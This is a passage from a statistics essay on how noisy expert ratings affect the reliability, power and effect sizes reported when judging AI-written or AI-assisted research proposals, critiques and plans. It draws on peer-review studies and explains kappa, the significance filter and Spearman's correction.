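The more encouraging evidence comes from LMCA, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that Cooper and colleagues built. Each item pairs a text defending a position with a critique of it, in areas such as decision theory, ethics or AI risk. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including how central its target is to the position, how damaging it is, how correct its claims are and how good it is overall. In one published example, four raters scored a critique of approval voting 0.35, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.27 overall.

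*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that the dataset held 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026, so more than half of the critiques had only one rater. To check agreement, four researchers had independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more had rated some of them. The group then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their ratings. Their instructions were to change a score only for reasons to do with the critique itself, not merely because others disagreed.

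On a measure that combines the scales, individual raters' scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. This comparison makes raters look more consistent than they are, because the final average includes each rater's own revised scores. Comparing individuals with each other is a stricter test. On 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.14 on average, while those of GPT-5, the best model tested at the time, differed from them by 0.21.

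Cooper and colleagues do not report a correlation or an ICC for the scores before discussion, so they have no exact counterpart to TASTE's 53%. Their closest measure is a ranking error, which counts how often a rater puts two critiques in the wrong order and gives more weight to mistakes about pairs whose scores are far apart. Measured against the final average, the raters' initial scores had errors of 0.007 to 0.024, compared with 0.173 for random guessing on the whole dataset. The raters evidently put most critiques in a similar order before they talked, although Cooper and colleagues warn that the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

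They also estimate that a model giving the best possible ratings would score only about 85 out of 100 on LMCA, because the human ratings are noisy. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the score is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average. If an ideal model's ratings equal the true scores, that correlation is the square root of the expert ratings' reliability, so the reliability is 0.85², or about 0.72. Two sets of ratings with that reliability would rank about 76% of random pairs the same way, and a true effect of 0.5 would appear as 0.42. The reliability of one expert's first impression would be somewhat different, because some of the ratings are averages and raters revised some scores after discussing large disagreements.

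### Why arguments were easier to rate

LMCA's raters had a narrower question than TASTE's researchers. They judged how well a critique undermines a particular text, which they could do without deciding whether the text's conclusion was true. In one case, raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on its strength. TASTE's researchers had to predict whether a project that nobody had carried out would produce something useful, and their differing expectations were the largest source of disagreement.

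Older research on peer review also suggests that raters agree more when the questions are narrow. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?* (Thelwall and Hołyst, 2023) describes a study in which nine judges assessed 36 health review articles. Their agreement (ICC) was 0.87 on how well the articles reported their search methods but only 0.40 on whether the data supported the conclusions.

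A detailed rubric probably helps too, but TASTE's researchers also had a long one. It defined most scores by comparison with people. A 3 meant an idea at the level of a research fellow, and a 4 meant a fellow on a good day. Researchers would need similar impressions of what fellows propose to apply it consistently. LMCA's rubric instead breaks the judgment into parts, but raters still found it hard to distinguish a strong attack on a minor point from a weak attack on a central one.

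LMCA's main raters also worked together and wrote the rubric themselves. They may agree because they have thought hard about what makes a good critique or because they share blind spots, and their agreement is consistent with either. Thelwall and Hołyst mention another study whose seven raters were its own authors, with an ICC of 0.96. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

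Finally, LMCA's critiques vary a lot in quality. Many of the AI-written ones are weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. TASTE's proposals probably vary less, because they all came from one model and Baig and colleagues kept only three of 80 drafts per question, partly by selecting for quality. But this difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the raters' errors were equally large in both studies, relative to their scales, the standard deviation of true scores would have to be about five times as large in LMCA to raise reliability from TASTE's 0.09 to 0.72.

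No study has separated these explanations. An experiment could help by having researchers who had never worked with LMCA's authors rate its critiques. TASTE is the closer match for a trial in which people propose experiments and outside experts score them. Reliability in such a trial might still be higher than 0.09 if differences in the writers' skill made their proposals vary more in quality than TASTE's, which were heavily filtered.

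### Peer review in other fields

Research ideas are hard to rate in other fields too. In an earlier experiment, 79 natural-language processing researchers reviewed ideas written by people and by an AI system. To measure agreement, the experimenters repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They took the ideas that one half had placed in the top and bottom quarters and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, reviewers for the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS 2021 and ICLR 2024 agreed 66.0% of the time on NeurIPS papers and 71.9% of the time on ICLR papers about language models.

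These percentages are higher than TASTE's 53% partly because they leave out the middling ideas. If scores follow bell curves, and we count the halves as agreeing when the second puts an idea on the same side of the median as the first, the figures convert as follows.

| | Split-panel agreement | Correlation between halves | Expected agreement on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | 56.1% | 0.12 | 54% |
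| NeurIPS 2021 papers | 66.0% | 0.31 | 60% |
| ICLR 2024 papers | 71.9% | 0.42 | 64% |

The correlation for ideas is close to TASTE's 0.09, even though the fields and reviewers were different. Finished papers seem easier to judge, probably because they contain results. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) is a follow-up in which researchers carried out the ideas. It found that reviewers of the completed projects considered more factors and noticed weaknesses that reviewers of the ideas alone had missed. However, some of the agreement at ICLR may arise because reviewers can read each other's reviews and change their scores.

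Even for finished papers, reviewers' decisions involve a lot of luck. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, in both years one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If the committees had chosen at random, that share would have been roughly three-quarters, because they reject most submissions.

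Journal reviewers show similar levels of agreement. Thelwall and Hołyst studied 505 theoretical papers submitted to *SciPost Physics*, which publishes its reviewers' scores. They expected these papers to be unusually easy to review, because an expert can follow the whole of a mathematical argument, but single-reviewer ICCs were only 0.36 for originality, 0.39 for significance and 0.40 for rigor. The median for the 16 earlier sets of journal recommendations they list is 0.28. They also cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Bornmann and colleagues as evidence that larger and more robust studies tend to find lower reliability, so the highest published figures may be too high.

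Reliability also depends on which aspect of a paper reviewers rate. *Unjournal data update* (Reinstein, 2025) gives The Unjournal's preliminary results, based on 95 evaluations it commissioned from experts on 49 papers. Reinstein measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which behaves much like a single-rater ICC for numerical scores. Alpha was 0.52 for overall quality and 0.54 for methods, but 0.19 for how much a paper advances knowledge and 0.03 for openness and replicability. For research on catastrophic risks, forecasting and the long-term future, alpha for overall quality was 0.22. That figure comes from only four papers, and alphas for other subjects ranged from −0.28 to 0.88, so it is weak evidence about the field.

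The Unjournal's evaluators also give a 90% interval for each score. If those intervals were well calibrated and errors were independent, one evaluator's interval would contain the other's best estimate about 76% of the time. The actual figure was 65% for overall quality and lower for every other criterion. Evaluators therefore seem to underestimate how noisy their own ratings are.

### Raw agreement and kappa

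High raw agreement can hide low reliability when one answer is much more common than the other. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists judged whether individual criticisms in reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals were correct. Where two scientists judged the same human-written criticism, they gave the same answer 84.7% of the time. But Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.12. Its formula is

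κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater answered independently, with the same overall share of yes and no answers.

The two figures imply that each scientist called about 90% of the criticisms correct. Two people who marked criticisms correct at random at that rate would agree about 83% of the time, so the observed 85% is barely better than chance. Out of 100 criticisms, both scientists would accept about 83, both would reject about 2, and they would disagree on the other 15, so they rarely agreed on which criticisms were wrong.

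Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it can even make kappa negative. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 despite exact agreement of 78.6%. Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one answer dominates. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) uses AC1 for this reason. Its reviewers agreed on 74% of answers about whether a text was free of hallucinations, but kappa was negative. For the human-written criticisms in the *Nature* study, AC1 was 0.81, which is conventionally called "almost perfect" agreement.

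Raw agreement or AC1 is useful for judging how often a second scientist would give the same verdict, but researchers need the reliability to work out how much noise shrinks a standardized effect. For yes/no ratings, kappa is close to the reliability because it is nearly the same as an ICC calculated on answers coded 1 and 0. Someone who mistook an AC1 of 0.81 for the reliability would expect noise to shrink the effect by 10%, whereas a kappa of 0.12 implies that noise shrinks it by about 65%. Kappa is low here partly because nearly all the criticisms were correct, just as an ICC is low when memos are all of similar quality.

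Raw agreement can hide differences in reliability. The scientists agreed on 87.6% of the AI-written criticisms, hardly more than for the human-written ones, but kappa was higher, at 0.47. By the same arithmetic, both scientists would reject about 7 in 100 AI-written criticisms, compared with 2 in 100 human-written ones. In this study, at least, experts agreed more about the AI's mistakes than about other people's, so a comparison of the two sources would have more reliable ratings for the AI-written criticisms.

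## How often does a noisy study miss a real benefit or exaggerate it?

If the assistant really adds half a point, the memo trial has only a 29% chance of showing a significant difference when one expert scores each memo. With perfectly reliable scores, the chance would be 84% with the same hundred memos. If the single-expert trial were repeated many times, the measured gain in the trials that reached significance would average about 0.9 points, nearly twice the real gain.

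### How reliability enters power

The usual test for a difference between two averages is the t-test. It divides the raw difference by its standard error, which is the amount the difference typically varies by chance from one trial to the next. With n outputs in each arm, the standard error is σ_X × √(2/n), so the test statistic will be roughly

Δ / (σ_X × √(2/n)) = d × √(n/2) = δ√ρ × √(n/2)

With 50 outputs per arm, the difference is significant if the t statistic is above 1.98 or below −1.98. If the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, the expected t statistic is 2.5 when the scores are perfectly reliable but only 1.37 when their reliability is 0.3, so the study with noisier scores has less power to detect the effect.

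| Reliability | Observed effect (d) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 0.72 | 0.42 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 27% |
| 0.09 | 0.15 | 12% |

The LMCA argument ratings have a reliability of roughly 0.72, and the 0.09 is the reliability implied by the agreement rate before discussion in Baig and colleagues' TASTE ratings. A trial with a better-than-even chance of detecting the benefit using the LMCA ratings would miss it about seven times in eight using the TASTE ratings.

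### When higher reliability lowers power

Psychologists argued in the 1970s about whether reliability and power always rise together. Overall and Woodward pointed out that a test of change in the same people can be most powerful when the change scores have a reliability of zero. Suppose a course raises everyone's true score by exactly five points. People's measured gains then differ only because of measurement error, so the gains have no reliability. If people had really gained different amounts, the measured gains would have varied more, making the average gain harder to detect.

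Overall and Woodward (1976), in *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance*, added that zero reliability is the extreme case of a continuous relationship. Nicewander and Price addressed the question in 1978 and 1983. *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (1993) explains that the paradox arises because reliability depends on the relative sizes of the true-score and error variances, while power depends on their absolute sizes.

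The same is true of a trial with two separate arms. In each row below, the assistant adds half a point and each arm has 50 memos.

| | True-score variance | Error variance | Reliability | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.23 | 29% |
| More careful rating | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.37 | 43% |
| More varied memos | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.63 | 16% |
| More similar memos | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.08 | 34% |

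Halving the error variance raises both reliability and power. Recruiting a wider range of writers raises reliability even more, but it cuts power almost in half.

Zimmerman and Zumbo wrote that this controversy was still not completely resolved, though much of it seems to come from people using "reliability" to mean precision in general. In the blog post *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision*, Luck Lab, a psychology laboratory, argues that reliability is the wrong way to think about data quality when comparing groups. That is good advice for someone who only wants to know whether a trial can detect a difference, because they can judge that directly from the standard error. But anyone comparing standardized effects between studies still needs the reliabilities.

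### What a null result shows

Suppose the memo trial finds a difference of 0.3 points with a p-value of 0.40, meaning that if the assistant had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 40% of the time. The organizers might report that AI assistance "did not significantly improve" the memos, and many readers would conclude that the assistant doesn't help.

The 95% confidence interval, a range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.4 to 1.0 points. The assistant might make memos slightly worse, have no effect, or improve them by half a point or a full point.

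A trial with 2,000 memos per arm could have the same p-value of 0.40. Its measured difference would be about 0.05 points, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, which is strong evidence against a half-point gain. A reader who saw only the p-values couldn't tell this trial, which nearly rules out a useful benefit, from the one that leaves the question open.

A null result from the smaller trial is weak evidence that the assistant is useless. The trial would give a null result 95% of the time if the assistant were useless and 71% of the time if it added half a point. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should therefore be only 57% confident that the assistant is useless after seeing a null result. With perfectly reliable scores, the same result would justify 86% confidence.

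### Two inconclusive comparisons

While developing TASTE, Baig and colleagues also had researchers compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones. The AI-written proposals came from a scaffold, a series of prompts that had Claude Opus 4.6 draft, filter and polish its ideas. They won about half the time, both against the human proposals and against proposals that the same model wrote without the scaffold. At face value, this suggests that the scaffold added nothing and that even a plain prompt produced proposals as good as people's.

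But the raters agreed with each other only about 50% of the time, and Baig and colleagues think both results are mostly due to noise. At a reliability of 0.09, even a true effect of 1.0 would be hard to see. Proposals that much better would win 76% of comparisons if the raters were perfect, but only 58% with these raters.

The raters had a harder job than in the main study because the proposals were almost twice as long, at roughly 500 words, and there was no discussion stage. Baig and colleagues concluded that the raters would have needed more time and a chance to discuss, and worried that their own instructions about style had unfairly helped the AI. The result did not change when they removed the comparisons they suspected were affected, but the ratings were so noisy that a real change would have been hard to detect.

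In an earlier, more realistic test in December 2025, they entered two AI-written proposals, the best of 40 from a different scaffold, in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship program. The selectors did not know that any proposals were AI-written, and none noticed. One proposal ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. These results give some reason to doubt that the scaffolds matched human researchers, but two proposals are far too few to settle the question.

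The other inconclusive comparison comes from medicine. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models plan research better when they can use a package of "skills" (written procedures and analysis tools) made by the researchers' own company. Six models planned an analysis of public gene-activity data to predict which lung-cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. They produced nine plans without the skills and twelve with them. Two experts rated every plan from 1 to 7 without knowing which plans used the skills.

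Plans made with the skills averaged 5.50 and the others 5.11. The difference of 0.39 points had a p-value of 0.156 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.90, so the skills may have done nothing or added almost a full point. Yao and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling their data, which tends to make intervals too narrow with so few outputs, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

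The experts hardly agreed, with a single-rater ICC of −0.15. True reliability can't be negative, but an estimate can fall below zero by chance when ratings of the same plan differ about as much as ratings of different plans. With only 21 plans, the true reliability could plausibly be as high as 0.25. Yao and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the disagreement, including poorly calibrated experts and plans too similar in quality.

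They also stress that the 0.39-point difference was smaller than the 0.67 points by which the two experts typically differed on the same plan. I don't think we can learn much from this comparison alone, because averaging over enough outputs can reveal a difference far smaller than the gap between two experts. In the memo trial, two experts would typically differ by about 1.7 points on the same memo, but a trial with thousands of memos would easily detect a half-point gain. The small number of plans was a bigger problem. Even with perfectly reliable scores, a study with nine outputs in one arm and twelve in the other has only about a 19% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5.

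### An effect too large for noise to hide

A study can be conclusive even when its raters agree imperfectly. Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, compared an AI system with 17 practising audiologists on 58 simulated cases, with another AI model playing the patient. Four other audiologists rated the transcripts without knowing which were the AI's, and two of them scored each transcript.

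The AI averaged 4.30 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.96 for the human audiologists. The AI scored higher on all 58 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1.15 to 1.54 points. Li and colleagues report a standardized effect of 1.84, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences between paired consultations. Dividing instead by the standard deviation within arms, as in the memo trial, gives about 2.5.

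The ICC was 0.57 for a single rater and 0.73 for the average of two raters. These figures could overstate the reliability within each arm. If the calculation pooled the AI and human consultations, it counted the large gap between them as true variance, and the within-arm reliability of the two-rater average would be only about 0.3. The result would still be just as clear, because the confidence interval already includes the effect of rater noise.

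Li and colleagues also repeated the analysis four times, leaving out a different rater each time, to check whether one unusual rater was responsible for the result. The standardized effect stayed between 1.39 and 1.93. All four raters favored the AI, by averages ranging from 0.64 to 2.34 points. We can therefore be much more confident that these raters preferred the AI's consultations than about how large the advantage was.

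This check can't detect a bias that all the raters share. They used the same 21-item rubric that had guided the AI's development, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the AI's instructions directly match items on it. Part of the AI's advantage may come from following instructions that match the raters' criteria.

### The significance filter

A small study can find a significant effect only if the observed effect is large. The smallest observed effect that is significant equals the critical value of the test multiplied by √(2/n), where n is the number of outputs per arm. For n = 20, this is 2.02 × √(2/20), or about 0.64. If the true effect is 0.5, every significant result in favor of the assistant overstates it.

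*Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* explains that, unless power is close to 100%, significant results overestimate the effect on average, because studies that overestimate by chance are more likely to reach significance. The following example assumes 20 outputs per arm and a true effect of 0.5.

| Reliability | Average of all results (d) | Chance of a significant benefit | Average of significant results (d) |
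|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 34% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 19% | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 13% | 0.82 |

Rater noise pulls the average of all results well below 0.5, but the significant results average more than 0.8. Statisticians measure this exaggeration with a ratio, which *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* defines as the average size of significant results divided by what the same study would find in a very large sample. At a reliability of 0.3, the exaggeration ratio is 0.82 / 0.27, or about 3. About 2% of the significant results would wrongly suggest that the assistant does harm.

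In larger studies, the significance filter removes fewer results and attenuation matters more. With a reliability of 0.3 and 50 outputs per arm, significant results average 0.52, which almost exactly matches the true effect only because the exaggeration from the filter happens to cancel the attenuation. With 200 outputs per arm, they average 0.31, which understates the true effect.

Noisy ratings don't shrink raw differences, so no shrinkage offsets the exaggeration. In the memo trial with one expert per memo, a gain has to reach 0.7 points to be significant, so every significant gain overstates the true gain of half a point.

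The filter distorts the literature because journals and authors favor significant results. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* cites a large project that repeated published psychology studies. The average effect was 0.403 in the original studies and 0.197 in the replications. Selection for significance is probably a major reason for the drop, though the replications may also have differed from the originals in other ways.

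Authors can apply the same filter within a study by choosing which outcomes to report. In the lung-cancer evaluation, the experts' ratings of methodological quality differed by 0.47 points between arms, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.95. Reporting that outcome alone would have made the study look like a success, but it was one of five, and its ICC was 0.02. Yao and colleagues reported all five and warned that the favorable ones might reflect selection.

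### Does an effect that survives noise deserve more trust?

In *Measurement error and the replication crisis*, Loken and Gelman (2017) call it a fallacy to assume that an effect that reaches significance despite noisy data must be even larger than it looks. People often assume this because noise makes effects harder to detect. Loken and Gelman compare measurement error to a heavy backpack. If someone runs fast while carrying one, it seems obvious that they would have run faster without it.

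The analogy fails because reaching significance in a small, noisy study also takes luck. With 20 memos per arm and a reliability of 0.3, significant results average 0.82, but new trials with perfect ratings would average only 0.5. Even if perfect judges rescored the same 40 memos, the average would still be about 0.8, because part of the luck was in which memos ended up in each arm.

Loken and Gelman supported their argument with a simulation that is more controversial. They generated samples with a weak relationship between two variables, added random error to both, and kept the samples in which the noisy data gave a significant result. In more than half of the smallest samples they kept, the estimate was larger with the added error than without it.

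The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objected in *Loken and Gelman's Simulation Is Not a Fair Comparison* that the simulation required only the noisy estimates to be significant, which gave them an advantage. When he applied the significance filter to each kind of estimate separately, the noisy ones were never larger on average. The table above shows the same pattern, with significant results averaging 0.87 with perfect scores and 0.82 at a reliability of 0.3. A PhD student also questioned the simulation in 2023, and Gelman posted the concerns on his blog, according to *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (2023).

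Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "noise". In an interview about the article, Gelman (2017) defined it broadly enough to include chance variation in small samples as well as poor measurement. Schimmack separates the two, and he is right that measurement error alone does not inflate significant estimates. But he agrees with the practical warning, writing in *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) that researchers cannot claim the true correlation is stronger than the one they observed, because selection for significance may have inflated it.

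*Clarifying the reliability paradox* likewise warns that readers have to consider both attenuation and the inflation that comes from small samples. It is reasonable to infer from noisy ratings that the real effect is bigger than the measured one if the study is large, or if the estimate comes from a set of studies that includes the null results, but not if the study is small and someone noticed it because its result was significant.

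### Counting ratings instead of outputs

Researchers can also make a study look more precise than it is by treating each rating as an independent observation. Suppose three experts score each of the hundred memos, and no two memos share an expert. The study then has 300 ratings but only 100 memos. If chance puts an unusually good memo in the assisted arm, all three of its ratings will tend to be high.

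An analysis that treats all the ratings as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of

√(1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

where k is the number of ratings per output. In the memo trial this factor is about 1.2. If the assisted memos scored 0.45 points higher, the wrong analysis would give a p-value of 0.03 and the right one 0.07. If the assistant had no effect, the wrong analysis would still find a significant difference about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

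The error is worse when the experts agree more, because a second or third rating then adds little to the first. With a single-rater reliability of 0.7, the false-positive rate would be about 20%.

The simplest solution is to average the ratings for each output and analyze the averages. Yao and colleagues averaged 42 expert ratings into 21 scores. In their main analysis, Li and colleagues averaged 232 ratings to compare 58 pairs of consultations. Their supporting test counted 115 pairs of ratings separately, with the AI ahead in 107. Those pairs aren't independent, since two raters often judged the same two consultations. That doesn't change the conclusion here, because the AI was ahead in all 58 cases, so a test based on cases would also strongly favor it.

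Averaging the ratings doesn't solve the problem if the outputs are related. The 21 lung-cancer plans came from six models working on one task, and two plans from the same model probably have more in common than plans from different models. The 21 plans therefore provide less information about AI models in general than 21 independent plans would.

Pairwise comparisons can hide the same problem, because one output can appear in many pairs. Before Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, a single proposal appeared in 40 of TASTE's 166 pairs, so an unusual judgment about it could have affected almost a quarter of the benchmark. For agreement between researchers, they calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole research questions, which keeps related comparisons together. But for the AI models' scores, their margin of error around chance treats the pairs as independent.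 The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, which is barely outside that margin. If the margin accounted for the repeated proposals, the model's score might not be distinguishable from guessing.

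## Can Spearman's correction recover the true effect?

Rater noise multiplies a standardized effect by the square root of the reliability, so dividing by the same square root undoes the shrinkage:

δ̂ = d / √ρₖ

The hat marks an estimate, and ρₖ is the reliability of the scores used to calculate d. In the memo trial, dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.23 recovers the true effect of about 0.6. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives an example in which an observed effect of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.25 imply a true effect of 0.80. Ellis points out that the correction works even when the reliability is low, as long as researchers know what it is.

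In practice, researchers have only an estimate of the ratings' reliability, often based on a few dozen outputs. The corrected effect can therefore be wrong because the measured effect (d), the reliability estimate, or both are inaccurate.

### From correlations to differences between groups

Spearman introduced the correction in 1904, for correlations. Del Giudice (2024), in *Disattenuation magic*, reproduces the original passage, which tells researchers to measure each of the two things at least twice, independently. How closely the repeated measurements agree shows how noisy they are. The corrected correlation is then

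r_true = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

where r_xy is the average correlation between measurements of the two different things, and r_xx and r_yy are the correlations between repeated measurements of the same thing. In a trial, the organizers know each memo's arm for certain, so only the scores need repeated measurements.

Spearman recalled in 1910 that the formula had "met with much opposition". He defended it by arguing that an estimated correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well people measured two things as on the things themselves. The same argument applies to a standardized effect.

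*Artifacts and Bias in Effect Sizes* credits Hunter and Schmidt with bringing such corrections into meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from many studies. *Obtaining Unbiased Results in Meta-Analysis* explains how to apply the corrections to correlations, group differences and experiments. It also notes that most published meta-analyses still ignore measurement error.

In the earlier comparison, the observed effects were 0.47 for capabilities research and 0.22 for safety research, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The correction turns both effects into 0.5, but the safety estimate becomes much less precise. With 50 outputs per arm, its standard error would be 0.45, compared with 0.21 for capabilities. A meta-analysis that weights studies by their precision would therefore give the capabilities trial more than four times as much weight.

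### A study of human and AI research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) gives enough detail to try the correction on real ratings. Its AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 Anthropic model, so the study is a poor guide to what current AI can do. It also compared AI with people rather than assisted people with unassisted ones, but the statistics are the same.

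Si's team recruited 49 researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each had ten days to write up one idea for prompting language models better, on one of seven topics such as coding or factuality. For every human idea, the AI system supplied one on the same topic. It generated 4,000 short drafts per topic, of which about 200 were distinct. It then ranked the remaining ideas by comparing them in pairs. Si also picked a third set of 49 by hand from the AI's output. A language model then rewrote every idea in a uniform style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time.

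In the experiment whose split panels agreed 56.1% of the time, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each. Two to four reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 on novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's ideas averaged about 0.8 points higher than the human ones on novelty. The experiment did not test whether they would work when carried out; that was left to a follow-up study.

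### Reconstructing the reliability

Si and colleagues do not report a reliability for the novelty scores, but a reader can estimate one from their standard deviations. Averaging several reviews of each idea reduces rater noise but not the real differences between ideas, so the more averaging narrows the spread of scores, the more of that spread was noise.

Within the human and AI arms, the standard deviation of novelty scores was 1.78 for single reviews and 1.33 for idea averages. Their squares, the variances, are 3.15 and 1.76. The 98 ideas had 228 reviews, or 2.33 each, so

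σ_T² + σ_E² = 3.15

σ_T² + σ_E² / 2.33 = 1.76

where σ_T² is the true-score variance and σ_E² is the error variance of one review. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 0.57 × σ_E² = 1.39. The error variance is therefore about 2.4 and the true-score variance about 0.7, practically the same as in the memo trial. The reliability is a little over 0.22 for a single review and about 0.40 for an idea's average.

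| Score | Raw difference | Standard deviation within arms | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single review | 0.80 | 1.78 | 0.45 |
| Idea average | 0.76 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| True score (reconstructed) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The corrected effect is 0.90, twice the 0.45 calculated from single reviews. If scores follow bell curves, an effect of 0.90 puts the average AI idea above about 82% of human ideas in true novelty score, compared with about 67% for an effect of 0.45.

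This reconstruction is rough because it treats every idea as having the average number of reviews, 2.33. The noise in an idea's average score depends on one divided by its number of reviews, and when ideas have different numbers of reviews, the average of that quantity is higher than 1/2.33. Allowing for this lowers the true-score variance to about 0.6 and raises the corrected effect to between 0.95 and 1.0.

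A bigger problem is that the corrected effect depends heavily on which ideas are in the sample. The hand-picked AI ideas beat the human ones by 0.92 points on novelty, slightly more than the other AI ideas did. But for that comparison, the same calculation gives a true-score variance of only 0.14, which raises the corrected effect to 2.4. Among the hand-picked ideas alone, the estimated true-score variance is negative, which is impossible for a variance. Si may have picked ideas that were all similarly novel, but with 49 ideas and 109 reviews, chance could also produce this estimate.

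### Choosing the right reliability

The formula must use the reliability of the same score used to calculate d. Dividing the idea-average effect of 0.57 by the square root of the single-review reliability would give 1.2, which is too high, while dividing the single-review effect of 0.45 by the square root of the idea-average reliability would give 0.7, which is too low.

The correction also needs a reliability coefficient that covers the right sources of error. Jané (2023) warns in *Artifact Corrections for Effect Sizes* that different coefficients capture different sources, so the wrong one corrects too much or too little. In the ideas study, each reviewer scored only a few ideas, so differences in reviewers' harshness count as error, and the reconstruction includes them.

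Cronbach's alpha, probably the most common reliability coefficient in psychology, would be a bad choice here. It measures how consistent the items of a test are with each other. With the five criteria as items, it would measure whether each reviewer's scores are consistent, but not whether another reviewer would score the same idea similarly. Alpha is about 0.78 here, largely because reviewers who found an idea exciting usually also gave it a high overall score. Using 0.78 in the formula would raise the single-review effect from 0.45 to only 0.51, while the right reliability raises it to 0.95.

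Finally, the formula requires the reliability within arms, but many studies report only the reliability in the whole sample. In the version of the memo trial where the assistant adds two points, the true effect is 2.4, but correcting with the inflated whole-sample reliability of 0.41 would give 1.8.

*Classical Measurement Errors* describes a way around this. The researcher converts d to a correlation, corrects the correlation with the whole-sample reliability, and converts it back. With arms of equal size, the steps are

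r = d / √(d² + 4)

r_c = r / √ρ_total

δ̂ = 2r_c / √(1 − r_c²)

In the memo example, the three steps give the right answer of 2.4. For small effects, dividing directly gives almost the same result. In the chapter's own example, a trial of a stress drug with an observed effect of 0.40 and a whole-sample reliability of 0.80, the three steps give 0.449 and dividing directly gives 0.447.

### A larger estimate with the same p-value

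The correction makes an effect look larger, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for it. It divides the effect and its standard error by the same number, so their ratio, the t statistic, stays the same. For the novelty averages, the t statistic is 2.8 before and after the correction. The p-value and the study's power don't change either, so a trial that had a 29% chance of detecting a half-point gain has the same chance after the correction.

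Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* summarizes similar warnings from a 1996 article by Muchinsky. Correcting a correlation does not improve the measurements behind it, and the corrected value is not suited to significance tests. Muchinsky did consider the correction useful for finding out whether a correlation is low because the measurements are noisy or because the two things are unrelated.

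The p-value does depend on whether the unit of analysis is the review or the idea. Si and colleagues first treated every review as independent, then repeated the test with one average per idea. The p-value for the AI's advantage in novelty rose from below 0.01 to 0.03. For excitement it rose from 0.04 to 0.08, so that result was no longer significant. These p-values include a Bonferroni correction, which apparently multiplies each one by five because there were five criteria. The idea-level results are more trustworthy because reviews of the same idea are not independent.

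The correction also widens the confidence interval. The observed effect of 0.57 has a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.98. *Artifacts and Bias in Effect Sizes* recommends dividing both limits by the square root of the reliability, which gives an interval from about 0.3 to 1.5 around the corrected effect of 0.9. The true effect could be modest or very large, even though the study was large by the standards of the field.

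### Allowing for uncertainty in the reliability

Even that interval is too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the reliability of the idea averages. The estimated reliability is 0.40, but with 98 ideas and only two to four reviews of each, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.59.

Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, examined the same shortcut for correlations. The most worrying results came from simulations with a true correlation of 0.9, reliabilities of 0.6 and data with more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. Intervals that should have contained the true correlation 95% of the time did so only 52% to 82% of the time, depending on the sample sizes. Moss's alternative, which adds the uncertainty in the reliabilities, managed 87% to 92%. Adapted to a difference between two arms, it is

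SE(δ̂)² = SE(d)² / ρₖ + d² × SE(ρₖ)² / (4ρₖ³)

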